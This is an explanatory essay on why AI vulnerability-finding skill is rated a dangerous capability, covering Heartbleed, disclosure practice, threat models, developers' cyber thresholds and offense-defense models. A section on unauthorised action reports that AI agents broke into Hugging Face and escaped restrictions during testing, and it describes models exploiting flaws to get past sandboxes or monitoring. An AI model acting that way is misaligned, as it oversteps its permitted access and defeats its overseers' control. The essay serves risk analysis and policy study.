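# Why AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities is treated as a dangerous capability, and what it could do to critical systems

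## How software flaws are found, exploited and repaired

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner does not allow. Attackers use such flaws to steal data, lock up files for ransom and shut down equipment. Defenders hunt for the same flaws to repair them. For decades, both jobs took skilled people a lot of time. AI models can now do a growing part of the work. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments test new models for this skill because attackers could use it to reach the systems that run power, water, hospitals and payments.

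CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the handling of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". An implicit policy is one that nobody writes down, such as the rule that a web server must not reveal its own passwords. Programming errors are only one cause. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* also lists design decisions, bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems. The consequences range from a stranger reading someone's private data to physical damage and injury.

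### The life of one flaw

OpenSSL is a free library (a package of ready-made code) that a large share of the world's web and mail servers use to encrypt connections. On 31 December 2011, its developers added a small feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to confirm that the connection is still open. Each message states its own length, and the new code used that number to prepare the reply without checking it against the message's actual length. A sender could therefore transmit a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back those few bytes plus whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. The extra data might be useless, or it might include passwords or the private key that protects all of the site's encrypted traffic.

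The flaw later became known as Heartbleed. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs its history. The faulty version came out on 14 March 2012, and Neel Mehta, a security specialist at Google, found the mistake on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team privately on 1 April. On 2 April a security firm, Codenomicon, independently found the same flaw and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the flaw, it decided to publish, and on 7 April it released a corrected version with a public warning. The correction added a single check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its actual length.

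A finder usually backs a private report with a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that researchers and software makers routinely exchange these so that the maker can see the flaw and fix it. The proof for Heartbleed needed only one malformed message, which drew a longer reply than it should have.

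Each site then had to install the OpenSSL update itself. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable at the start. Two days after the flaw was announced, 11% were still vulnerable, and almost two months later 3% were. The biggest sites were fastest, with all but five of the top hundred safe within 24 hours. Traffic records from four networks contained exploit attempts from almost 700 sources, the first of them less than a day after the announcement. The records showed no earlier attempts, but they covered only a small part of the internet, so earlier attacks elsewhere remain possible. The update also could not undo a theft that had already happened. A site whose private key had leaked needed a new key and a new certificate (the file browsers use to check the site's identity). Of the sites still vulnerable after 48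 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and one in seven of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

An **exploit** is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access, run commands or cause a failure. Until 7 April 2014, Heartbleed was a **zero-day**, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. It then became an **n-day**, a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but can still be exploited on any machine whose operator has not installed it. The **exposure window** runs from when an attacker could first use a flaw to when the operator of a given system installs the fix. For a site that adopted the faulty OpenSSL on its first day and updated on the day of the fix, the window was 754 days, although all the attacks that Durumeric and colleagues could document came after the flaw became public.

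An n-day can be easier to attack than a zero-day because anyone can compare the versions of the program from before and after the fix, and the lines that changed usually point to the flaw. Someone looking for a zero-day may have to search the whole program, but according to the Hindustan Times' account of Google's research, finding an n-day takes little more than the two versions and the maker's notes on what changed.

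### Counting flaws

Once a flaw is public, it normally gets an entry in a shared catalogue, **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record for each flaw. Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries, including software makers and research groups, can assign CVE numbers. They published 48,150 entries in 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the 2026 count had reached 97,664 or 100,222 by mid-November, depending on who was counting.

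That doubling is weak evidence that software got worse, because the catalogue grows as people look harder for flaws. The catalogue is also incomplete, because cloud providers often repair software on their own machines without requesting a number, as Google's threat researchers pointed out in the study behind Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws in the catalogue. In 2021 CISA therefore set up a separate, much shorter list, **KEV** (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities). To be listed, a flaw needs three things: a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has used it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, usually an update. CISA counts failed attempts, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to be attacked. It does not count researchers' proofs of concept or scans that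 look for vulnerable machines. A June 2026 directive (CISA, 2026) makes KEV status one of four factors in how fast US federal agencies must repair a flaw. The others are whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives.

Estimates of the share of known flaws that attackers have exploited vary by source. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that set up its list of exploited flaws, put it at under 4%, using data going back to 2019. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* reported that the security firm VulnCheck put it at about 1.4% for 2026, after adding 1,363 flaws to its own list. Google's researchers put it at 0.23%. These sources keep different lists and see different attacks, so the percentages are best read as minimums. By all three estimates, the great majority of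 catalogued flaws have never been observed in an attack.

### What vulnerability research involves

Vulnerability research means finding flaws, working out what they would let an attacker do, and showing that they can be exploited. Much of the work is reading code. A researcher follows outside data through a program and asks at each step what the programmer assumed about it. If the maker keeps the source code secret, the researcher first has to reconstruct the program's logic from the finished product, which is slower. The Heartbleed mistake is obvious once somebody points to the line, but it was hard to spot because OpenSSL has hundreds of thousands of lines and most of its assumptions are sound.

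Machines have long helped with another part of the job through fuzzing, in which a test program feeds the target enormous numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzing is cheap and can run unattended for weeks, but on its own it misses flaws that cause no crash. A server that received a false heartbeat length usually kept working and sent back too much data, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed the flaw. To catch it by fuzzing, testers needed an additional tool to monitor which parts of memory the program read.

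Most crashes only stop the program, so a researcher has to work out whether an attacker could control which part of memory changes when the program fails, and what it changes to. Modern operating systems deliberately make this control harder, for example by shuffling the layout of memory each time a program starts. Turning a promising crash into a reliable exploit could take a specialist weeks. The researcher also has to work out who could use the flaw. One that a stranger can reach over the network is worth far more than one that requires an account on the machine. The worst flaws are "wormable", meaning that an attack can spread from one machine to the next without anyone clicking on anything.

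Even a reliable exploit may give an attacker only limited access. Browsers, for instance, run web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off area with few permissions. An attacker who takes over a page needs another flaw to leave the sandbox and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's rights. Researchers call such a sequence a chain. The Hindustan Times reported that in August 2026 attackers were chaining two flaws in a system that offices use to manage printers, which let an outsider without a password run commands on the server.

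Few people could do all of this. The work requires knowledge of processors, operating systems and the target itself, and patience for long searches that lead nowhere. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, describes finding complex attack routes and building chains as tasks that took years of specialised expertise. The shortage of experts held back attackers, but it also left flaws unfixed. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that many old flaws survived because finding them was too slow or too expensive, or because makers preferred to spend the money on new features. Heartbleed fits that account fairly well, since it was an easily understood mistake in code that much of the internet relied on, and it lasted two years.

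### Who attacks, and what they could do before AI

A threat actor is a person or group that attacks computer systems. Threat actors are usually ranked by skill and money, and before AI the main difference between the ranks was whether they could produce their own exploits.

Novices ran tools that other people had written, against weak passwords and n-days (flaws that already had a fix), and rarely knew how to repair a tool when it failed. Criminal groups were better organised. Many split the work, with one gang breaking into companies and selling the access to another, which carried out the extortion. These groups relied mostly on stolen passwords and exploits for n-days, but some used zero-days. In 2023, for example, the Cl0p gang used one in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from organisations around the world.

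Commercial brokers buy zero-days from independent researchers and resell them. Other companies sell finished spyware, mainly to governments. The best known of these is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose Pegasus software entered iPhones through flaws that Apple did not know about, in some versions without the owner touching the phone.

States had the most resources. CERT-EU notes that state-linked groups have long run vulnerability research programmes at a scale most defenders cannot match. A state could also stockpile zero-days and wait years for the right target. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, used four Windows zero-days, more than any criminal group of the time would have used in one operation.

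### Critical systems and operational technology

Stuxnet was unusual for its time because it caused physical damage. Computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, are called operational technology, or OT. Repairing flaws in OT is different from repairing them in office computers because operators expect OT to last for decades and may have to stop the process it runs to install an update.

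A critical system is one whose failure interrupts an essential service, such as power, water, health care, payments or communications. The term also covers software that many such systems depend on, so OpenSSL qualifies even though it controls no machinery. Supermarket refrigeration is a less obvious example. In October 2026 saboteurs attacked the refrigeration of about 700 French supermarkets, and France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The French government's computer emergency team found that the equipment the attackers had broken into included the Dixell XWEB, a shop refrigeration controller. The manufacturer stopped issuing fixes for these controllers in March, according to Clubic. Operators can therefore only shield them from the internet or replace them.

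### The customs of repair

Most well-meaning researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, divides this process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, which checks the report, ranks it against everything else in its queue and prepares a fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in when many companies share the faulty component or when a maker does not answer. The parties tell the public only after these steps, and the people who run the software then install the fix.

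The period of secrecy between the private report and public disclosure is called the embargo. The argument for it is that a public warning without a fix helps attackers more than users. But users are meanwhile running software that somebody knows is unsafe, and a maker under no pressure may not act on the report. The usual compromise is a deadline. For years Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, gave makers 90 days before it published, and CERT/CC's default was 45.

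An embargo becomes more likely to leak with every week and every additional party, and CERT/CC warns that "if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too". Both problems arose with Heartbleed. Codenomicon found the flaw twelve days after Google did, and word had already spread privately among a few large firms. CloudFlare and Akamai had time to repair their servers before the announcement, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw at the same time as everybody else, including attackers. In October 2026, secrecy also failed for PHP, a language that many websites run on. A video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were circulating before the official fix came out on 21 October.

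Large software makers save up their fixes for ordinary flaws and release them on a fixed day. Microsoft has used the second Tuesday of the month since 2003. A known date lets administrators plan time to test the updates, since a bad patch can stop a hospital's computers just as an attack can. Microsoft repaired 622 flaws in July 2026 and more than a thousand in November, according to Clubic. Attackers can study the fixes as soon as they are released, so organisations need to install them before attackers work out how to exploit the flaws. Organisations took a median of 43 days to repair KEV-listed flaws completely, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That pace is tolerable only while few attackers can turn a new fix into a working exploit in less time.

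## The case for treating vulnerability research as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is a skill that could contribute to severe harm, whatever its everyday uses. People who apply the term to vulnerability research expect AI to enable many more attackers to exploit flaws before they are fixed and to find flaws that nobody has reported. Their argument takes the form of a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, how, and with what help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes how developers build threat models in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers usually start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and work back to the steps that an attacker would struggle to complete without AI.

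### From a model's skill to a failed service

The argument has five steps. First, a model becomes good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Second, threat actors get hold of it, or of another model as good. Third, more people find flaws, faster and more cheaply. Fourth, attackers exploit those flaws in critical systems before operators have installed the fixes. Fifth, essential services fail as a result.

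The case assumes that models get better at finding vulnerabilities as they improve in general, whether or not their developers want this. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that developers could train models capable of cyber offence "without actively seeking these capabilities". Their definition of cyber offence covers discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and what an attacker does after getting in, such as choosing the next move and avoiding detection. In 2023 this was a forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for this work, to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

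Threat actors could get access by opening an ordinary account and disguising what they are doing, stealing the model's parameters from its developer, or waiting for someone to release a comparable model that anyone can download. They could also distil a model, which means training their own on its answers, and NDTV reported that OpenAI was seeing more attempts to do so. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber capability would not stay with a few American labs for long, since techniques spread and competitors adapt. The prediction suits OpenAI, which sells AI tools and used the same plan to argue for giving defenders wide access to them. But it is hard to dispute, because other developers have regularly caught up with the leading models.

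Access to AI that can find vulnerabilities will lead to more flaws being found and more attacks only if attackers lack expert labour. A state agency that wants a way into a new target may well lack it, but a gang that gets in with stolen passwords gains little from a better way of finding flaws.

An attacker can compromise a critical system by obtaining a working exploit and reaching the machine before its operator installs a fix. AI can speed up both attackers and defenders, because it can help write fixes as well as exploits. The argument therefore depends on AI speeding up attackers more. The reason to expect this is that much of the delay in fixing a system has nothing to do with skill. A water company that has to stop its pumps to install an update will wait for a convenient night, however quickly the manufacturer wrote the update.

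Finally, a break-in has to interrupt a service for long enough that the operator cannot work around it. Many break-ins result in stolen data but no interruption. The Frontier Model Forum suggests several precedents for working out worst cases, including the Morris worm of 1988, which spread through the early internet, and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

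Since all five steps have to hold, doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The number of attacks that would follow if the chain held is a separate question, because attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers who can repeat attempts with little effort can therefore make up for a low success rate, but not if one of the steps is false. For example, if operators reliably install fixes before exploits arrive, all thousand attempts will fail for that same reason.

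### What a sudden enhancement would change

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the main danger advanced AI poses in cybersecurity is lowering the cost of attacks. According to the paper, vulnerability research and exploit development have been "natural barriers" that kept advanced attacks in the hands of skilled, well-funded groups. Finding a single zero-day can take months of specialist work. The paper distinguishes two effects of AI on attackers: capability uplift, which lets people carry out attacks that were beyond them, and throughput uplift, which lets people carry out more attacks of a familiar kind, and faster.

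When flaws become cheaper to find, products that were safe because they were not worth the trouble lose that protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist costs $20,000 a month and has a one-in-four chance each month of finding a usable flaw in some product. A flaw then costs $80,000 on average to find, and nobody out for profit would search a product whose flaws bring in $50,000. If a model could make the same search for $500 with the same odds, a flaw would cost $2,000. A person able to break into iPhones had little reason to spend months on a supermarket refrigeration controller. At $2,000, the controller becomes a reasonable target for a criminal and an easy one for a government that wants to cause disruption.

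The number of searches would also no longer depend on the number of specialists. An attacker could run many copies of a model at once, each on a different program, limited by what they could spend on computing. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same reasoning to whole attacks, arguing that a fully automated system could work continuously on more targets than people can attend to.

Weaker groups could gain the most. A state with its own research programme would get more speed out of a model, while a criminal gang could get a steady supply of its own zero-days, which few gangs have ever had. Most AI companies have therefore written their policies around attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these policies generally leave out the strongest attackers, although they could do the greatest harm. It also leaves open whether the danger is one group becoming able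 to cause a catastrophe or many novices together overwhelming defenders. The answer affects what testers should look for, because a model that made ordinary attacks fifty times more frequent might never produce an exploit that impressed a specialist.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. With ten years' warning, operators could plan to replace old controllers with equipment that is easy to update. If the change arrives with a single new model, they have to face it with the equipment they already own.

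### The assumption that few people can find serious flaws

*AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* is a Hindustan Times opinion article by Goldstein, who directs the Wicked Problems Lab at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. He argues that digital security as a whole assumes that catastrophic flaws are hard to find, and that the few people able to find them are known and "mostly on our side". He traces three habits to this assumption: taking weeks to prepare a fix, installing fixes once a month, and leaving some flaws in place.

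A software maker can safely take weeks to fix a flaw only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. If others find the flaw independently at an average rate of r times a year, the chance that at least one does so during an embargo of t years is 1 − e^(−rt). If, to use invented rates again, others find it once in ten years on average, the chance of a second discovery during a two-month embargo is under 2%. If AI multiplied that rate by twenty, the chance would be 28%, and the maker would have to finish the fix in about three days to bring it back under 2%. An embargo of the same length can therefore become reckless even if the maker's behavior doesn't change.

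Monthly patching relies on attackers needing weeks to work backwards from a fix to the flaw. That delay gives administrators time to test an update before installing it. If a model can find the flaw in a day, every machine that waits for the next maintenance date stays open to attack for most of a month. Some owners also keep old systems running despite known or suspected flaws because they assume nobody able to exploit the flaws is likely to look for them. That assumption fails if models make searching easy, and faster patching cannot protect equipment that no longer receives updates.

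Goldstein's example is the PHP emergency of October 2026. AI models, including OpenAI's, helped find the flaws, and the finders reported them privately in August. PHP's maintainers worked on a fix for two months, but Amazon saw somebody trying to exploit the flaws four days before the public announcement. Within days of the announcement, attackers had broken into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The US National Security Agency told organisations to take their websites offline if they could not repair them at once, and six European countries temporarily took down some government sites. Goldstein calls this close to the best case, since well-meaning people found the flaws first and had a fix ready.

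The episode is better evidence for Goldstein's point about speed than for his point about the scarcity of talent. The secret got out before the official fix, so the early attempt may have resulted more from a leak than from anyone's skill at finding flaws. Talented researchers were also never as scarce, or as friendly, as he suggests. Two teams found Heartbleed independently, and states and spyware companies have long had capable researchers. Goldstein's claim that finding such a flaw will soon take only a prompt is a prediction. But his argument depends only on a large increase in the supply of talent, however rare it was before.

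### Why developers test for this skill in particular

A developer cannot easily leave skill at finding vulnerabilities out of a model that writes good software. A model that repairs programs has to recognise mistakes in them, and attackers start from the same mistakes. Companies' choice of tests reflects this overlap. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software projects, among the tests that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have cited in connection with cyber risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together for Astra, which was then unreleased. A developer's intentions are a poor guide to whether a model has the skill, because it can appear without anyone aiming for it.

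Attackers and defenders also want much the same help. A hospital's security team and an extortion gang can send a model the same program and the same question, which may not reveal whose system it is or what they will do with the answer. If a developer blocks all such requests, defenders lose the help too. OpenAI therefore screens customers as well as requests. According to NDTV, it offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers who do authorised security work.

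This kind of control requires the developer to run the model on its own computers. Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually, watching how people use it, and restricting or withdrawing it if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot do this, because users can remove the safety controls and copies remain in use after the developer takes down the original. Defenders benefit from open models too, as Goldstein acknowledges, so the fact that a release cannot be undone does not settle whether to release one. But a test run after the release comes too late to change the decision.

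OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the most serious risks, sets five conditions for tracking a capability closely. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new in that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Vulnerability research is well suited to measurement, because an exploit either works on a test system or does not. Newness is harder to establish, since states could already find zero-days in 2021. OpenAI therefore counts an outcome as new if the same attacker could not have achieved it before, or not at the same scale or cost. The last condition is also debatable for cyberattacks, because operators can often restore computers from backups, but a patient's death during a hospital outage cannot be reversed.

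### Misuse by people and unauthorised action by models

A person can misuse a model to break into a power company, but a model can also break into a system that nobody told it to attack. This can happen when the model runs into an obstacle during a task, such as a restriction on its own network access, and exploits a flaw to get past it. Vetting customers and refusing malicious requests do little to prevent this, because the original request may be legitimate.

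Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when someone misuses it or when it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. Testing a model's skill at vulnerability research helps assess both risks. For misalignment, a developer must also test whether the model tends to use the skill when it should not.

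Unauthorised action by the model itself needs fewer steps than misuse, because no threat actor has to get hold of the model. It already runs on its developer's computers, which are the nearest target. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI might lose its ability to track and limit every other risk if a model that can carry out a long series of actions alone also gets past the company's sandboxes or monitoring. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, even if it never releases the model.

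In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had given them, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models from other leading labs had also escaped their restrictions during testing. Hugging Face is not a critical system like a power grid, but the break-in required no malicious customer, stolen model or open-weight release, so controls on access alone would not have prevented it.

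### How the view entered law and company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, lists nine dangerous capabilities, starting with cyber offence. It is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It recommends treating alarming test results as grounds for delaying or pausing a model's training as well as its release.

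The US government adopted a similar view that October. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 concerned large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One danger it listed was that such models could enable powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

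Companies voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its safety policy under the code, defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems". A model could create this risk by making attacks much easier to begin or much more damaging, and OpenAI's first example is automated vulnerability discovery.

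OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The two financial limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An attack that closed a region's hospitals for a month might well exceed the Act's limit without coming near the framework's. People who disagree about whether vulnerability research is dangerous may have different amounts of damage in mind.

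OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, already included the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. The second version, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, which are levels of skill at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which means carrying out a whole attack on a fairly well-protected system. It can also qualify through vulnerability research alone, by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI expects such a model to increase the number of attacks of existing kinds, and requires safeguards before releasing it.

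A model reaches **Critical** if, when equipped with tools and left to work without a person's help, it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only "a high level desired goal". OpenAI fears that one person or group could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems. Safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified them.

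The boundary between High and Critical is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In a later post about cyber resilience, OpenAI explained that High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which nearly meets the definition of Critical. The remaining differences are how many systems the model can handle and whether a person has to help. OpenAI applied those standards when it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

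These definitions may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels the company had imagined years earlier. OpenAI was still using the two levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. The Insider described that level in the same terms as the 2025 text.

Other large developers had comparable thresholds in January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum:

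| Company | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws and automate the work of exploiting them |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and repair them (one of three thresholds) |
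| Microsoft, "High" | Help a person of low to medium skill create highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new strategies against hardened targets |

Nearly all of these companies treat the discovery of zero-days as a threshold. Only Meta's definition includes whether flaws can be exploited before defenders fix them. Under the other definitions, a model could cross the threshold even if defenders fixed every flaw it found before anyone used it. That is defensible for an early warning, because a developer can test what a model finds more easily than it can predict how fast others will install updates. But crossing such a threshold establishes only part of the argument for danger. The definitions also depend on words such as "significant" and "hardened",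 and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have not agreed on what these mean.

### Google DeepMind's method: where AI lowers the cost of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to define "significant" in more practical terms. Their method tracks what each attack in a fixed set of typical cyberattacks costs the attacker, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

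They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports of other incidents, and selected seven representative types of attack. They divided each attack into the stages of a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which run from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each stage, analysts estimate how much time, labour and knowledge the work has traditionally required, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Testers then build tasks around the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck, and measure how much a model reduces the time, labour and knowledge needed. Finally, they combine the results into a single score, which can give more weight to common or especially harmful attacks.

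How much a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities speeds up an attack depends on how long that stage would otherwise take. Suppose an attack takes 20 weeks of vulnerability research and 4 weeks of everything else. A model that cuts the research by 90% reduces the total from 24 weeks to 6, while one that cuts everything else by 90% reduces it only to 20.4. If the attacker instead uses an exploit that somebody has already published, the research takes almost no time, so even a model that is very good at finding flaws would save the attacker almost no time.

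The method depends on knowing how much time and money a human attacker spends on each stage, and criminals and intelligence services do not publish those figures. It is also hard to carry out in full. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since surpassed, they reported how many of 50 challenges it solved, which does not show how much time or money the model would save an attacker. Their study of bottlenecks did find that other testers had concentrated on exploits and paid too little attention to how AI might help attackers avoid detection and keep their access, which attackers still have to do after an exploit works.

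## The case that defenders gain more than attackers

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. People who think defenders gain more accept that models make attacks easier, but they expect software makers to use the same skill earlier and more thoroughly, until attackers have few flaws left to exploit.

### What software makers have that attackers lack

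The maker of a closed-source product has source code that attackers can't see. (Open-source projects such as OpenSSL lack this advantage because anyone can read their code.) A maker can also search for flaws before release, when they haven't harmed anyone and fixing them takes only programmers' time. After release, a single fix protects every machine that installs the update, even from attackers who found the flaw years ago and kept it secret. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, adds that defensive AI systems could share what they find, so that one discovery quickly protects everyone who uses the affected program.

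AI developers can extend this lead by giving software makers a new model before anyone else gets it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), the model reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Nobody disclosed how serious those were, but an earlier round with Claude Opus had found 22, 14 of them high-severity.

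Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders must build AI hacking skill themselves, because refusals and filters cannot stop attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. They want developers to train attacking agents inside audited cyber ranges (simulated networks where an attack harms nobody) and pass the lessons on to agents that only defend. They are not optimistic about the present, though, and cite recent work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders.

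*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for both attackers and defenders. Attackers have to get through every layer of defence, they are outnumbered, and attacks take time. But they need only one success, they choose the target and the moment, and, unlike defenders, they do not have to keep services such as a hospital's running while they work. Which side gains when both get better tools depends on how their efforts interact, so it cannot be determined from such a list.

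### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a small mathematical model of that interaction. Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is

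A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and two sides that search equally well, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, most of the attacker's discoveries are already useless, and further searching by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is far more than twice as good.

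The formula also shows the value of giving defenders a model first. If the defender has found 90 flaws and the attacker 10, the attacker is left with one zero-day on average, compared with 81 if the numbers are reversed.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if the discoveries overlap more than chance would produce, or if searching gets harder as it goes on. Overlap helps the defender, because the attacker keeps finding flaws the defender has already repaired. This could matter a lot if attackers and software makers end up using the same few AI models. The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is more fragile. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws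 faster than programmers introduce new ones, and they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

The model also leaves out the installation of patches. A flaw stops counting in the model as soon as the defender finds it, but real machines stay open to attack until their operators update them.

### Speed, persistence and installation

At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled both the search for flaws and the period after a flaw becomes public. They assumed that the number of flaws a searcher finds per week falls over time as

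R = C × t^(−α)

where t is the number of weeks since the search began, C is the starting rate, and α is how quickly the discoveries dry up. They estimated these numbers from earlier studies. Basic fuzzing starts fast (C of about 85) but has an α between 2 and 4. People in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, start slowly as a group (C of about 6), but their α is only about 0.4.

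With an α of 3, the fuzzer finds about 40 flaws in weeks two through four and only about 3 more after that, however long it runs. The people find about 97 by the end of the first year and more than 400 in ten years. Lohn and Jackson also imagined an AI system that starts at the human rate but has an α one-tenth as large. It would find about 270 flaws in a year and 2,500 in ten.

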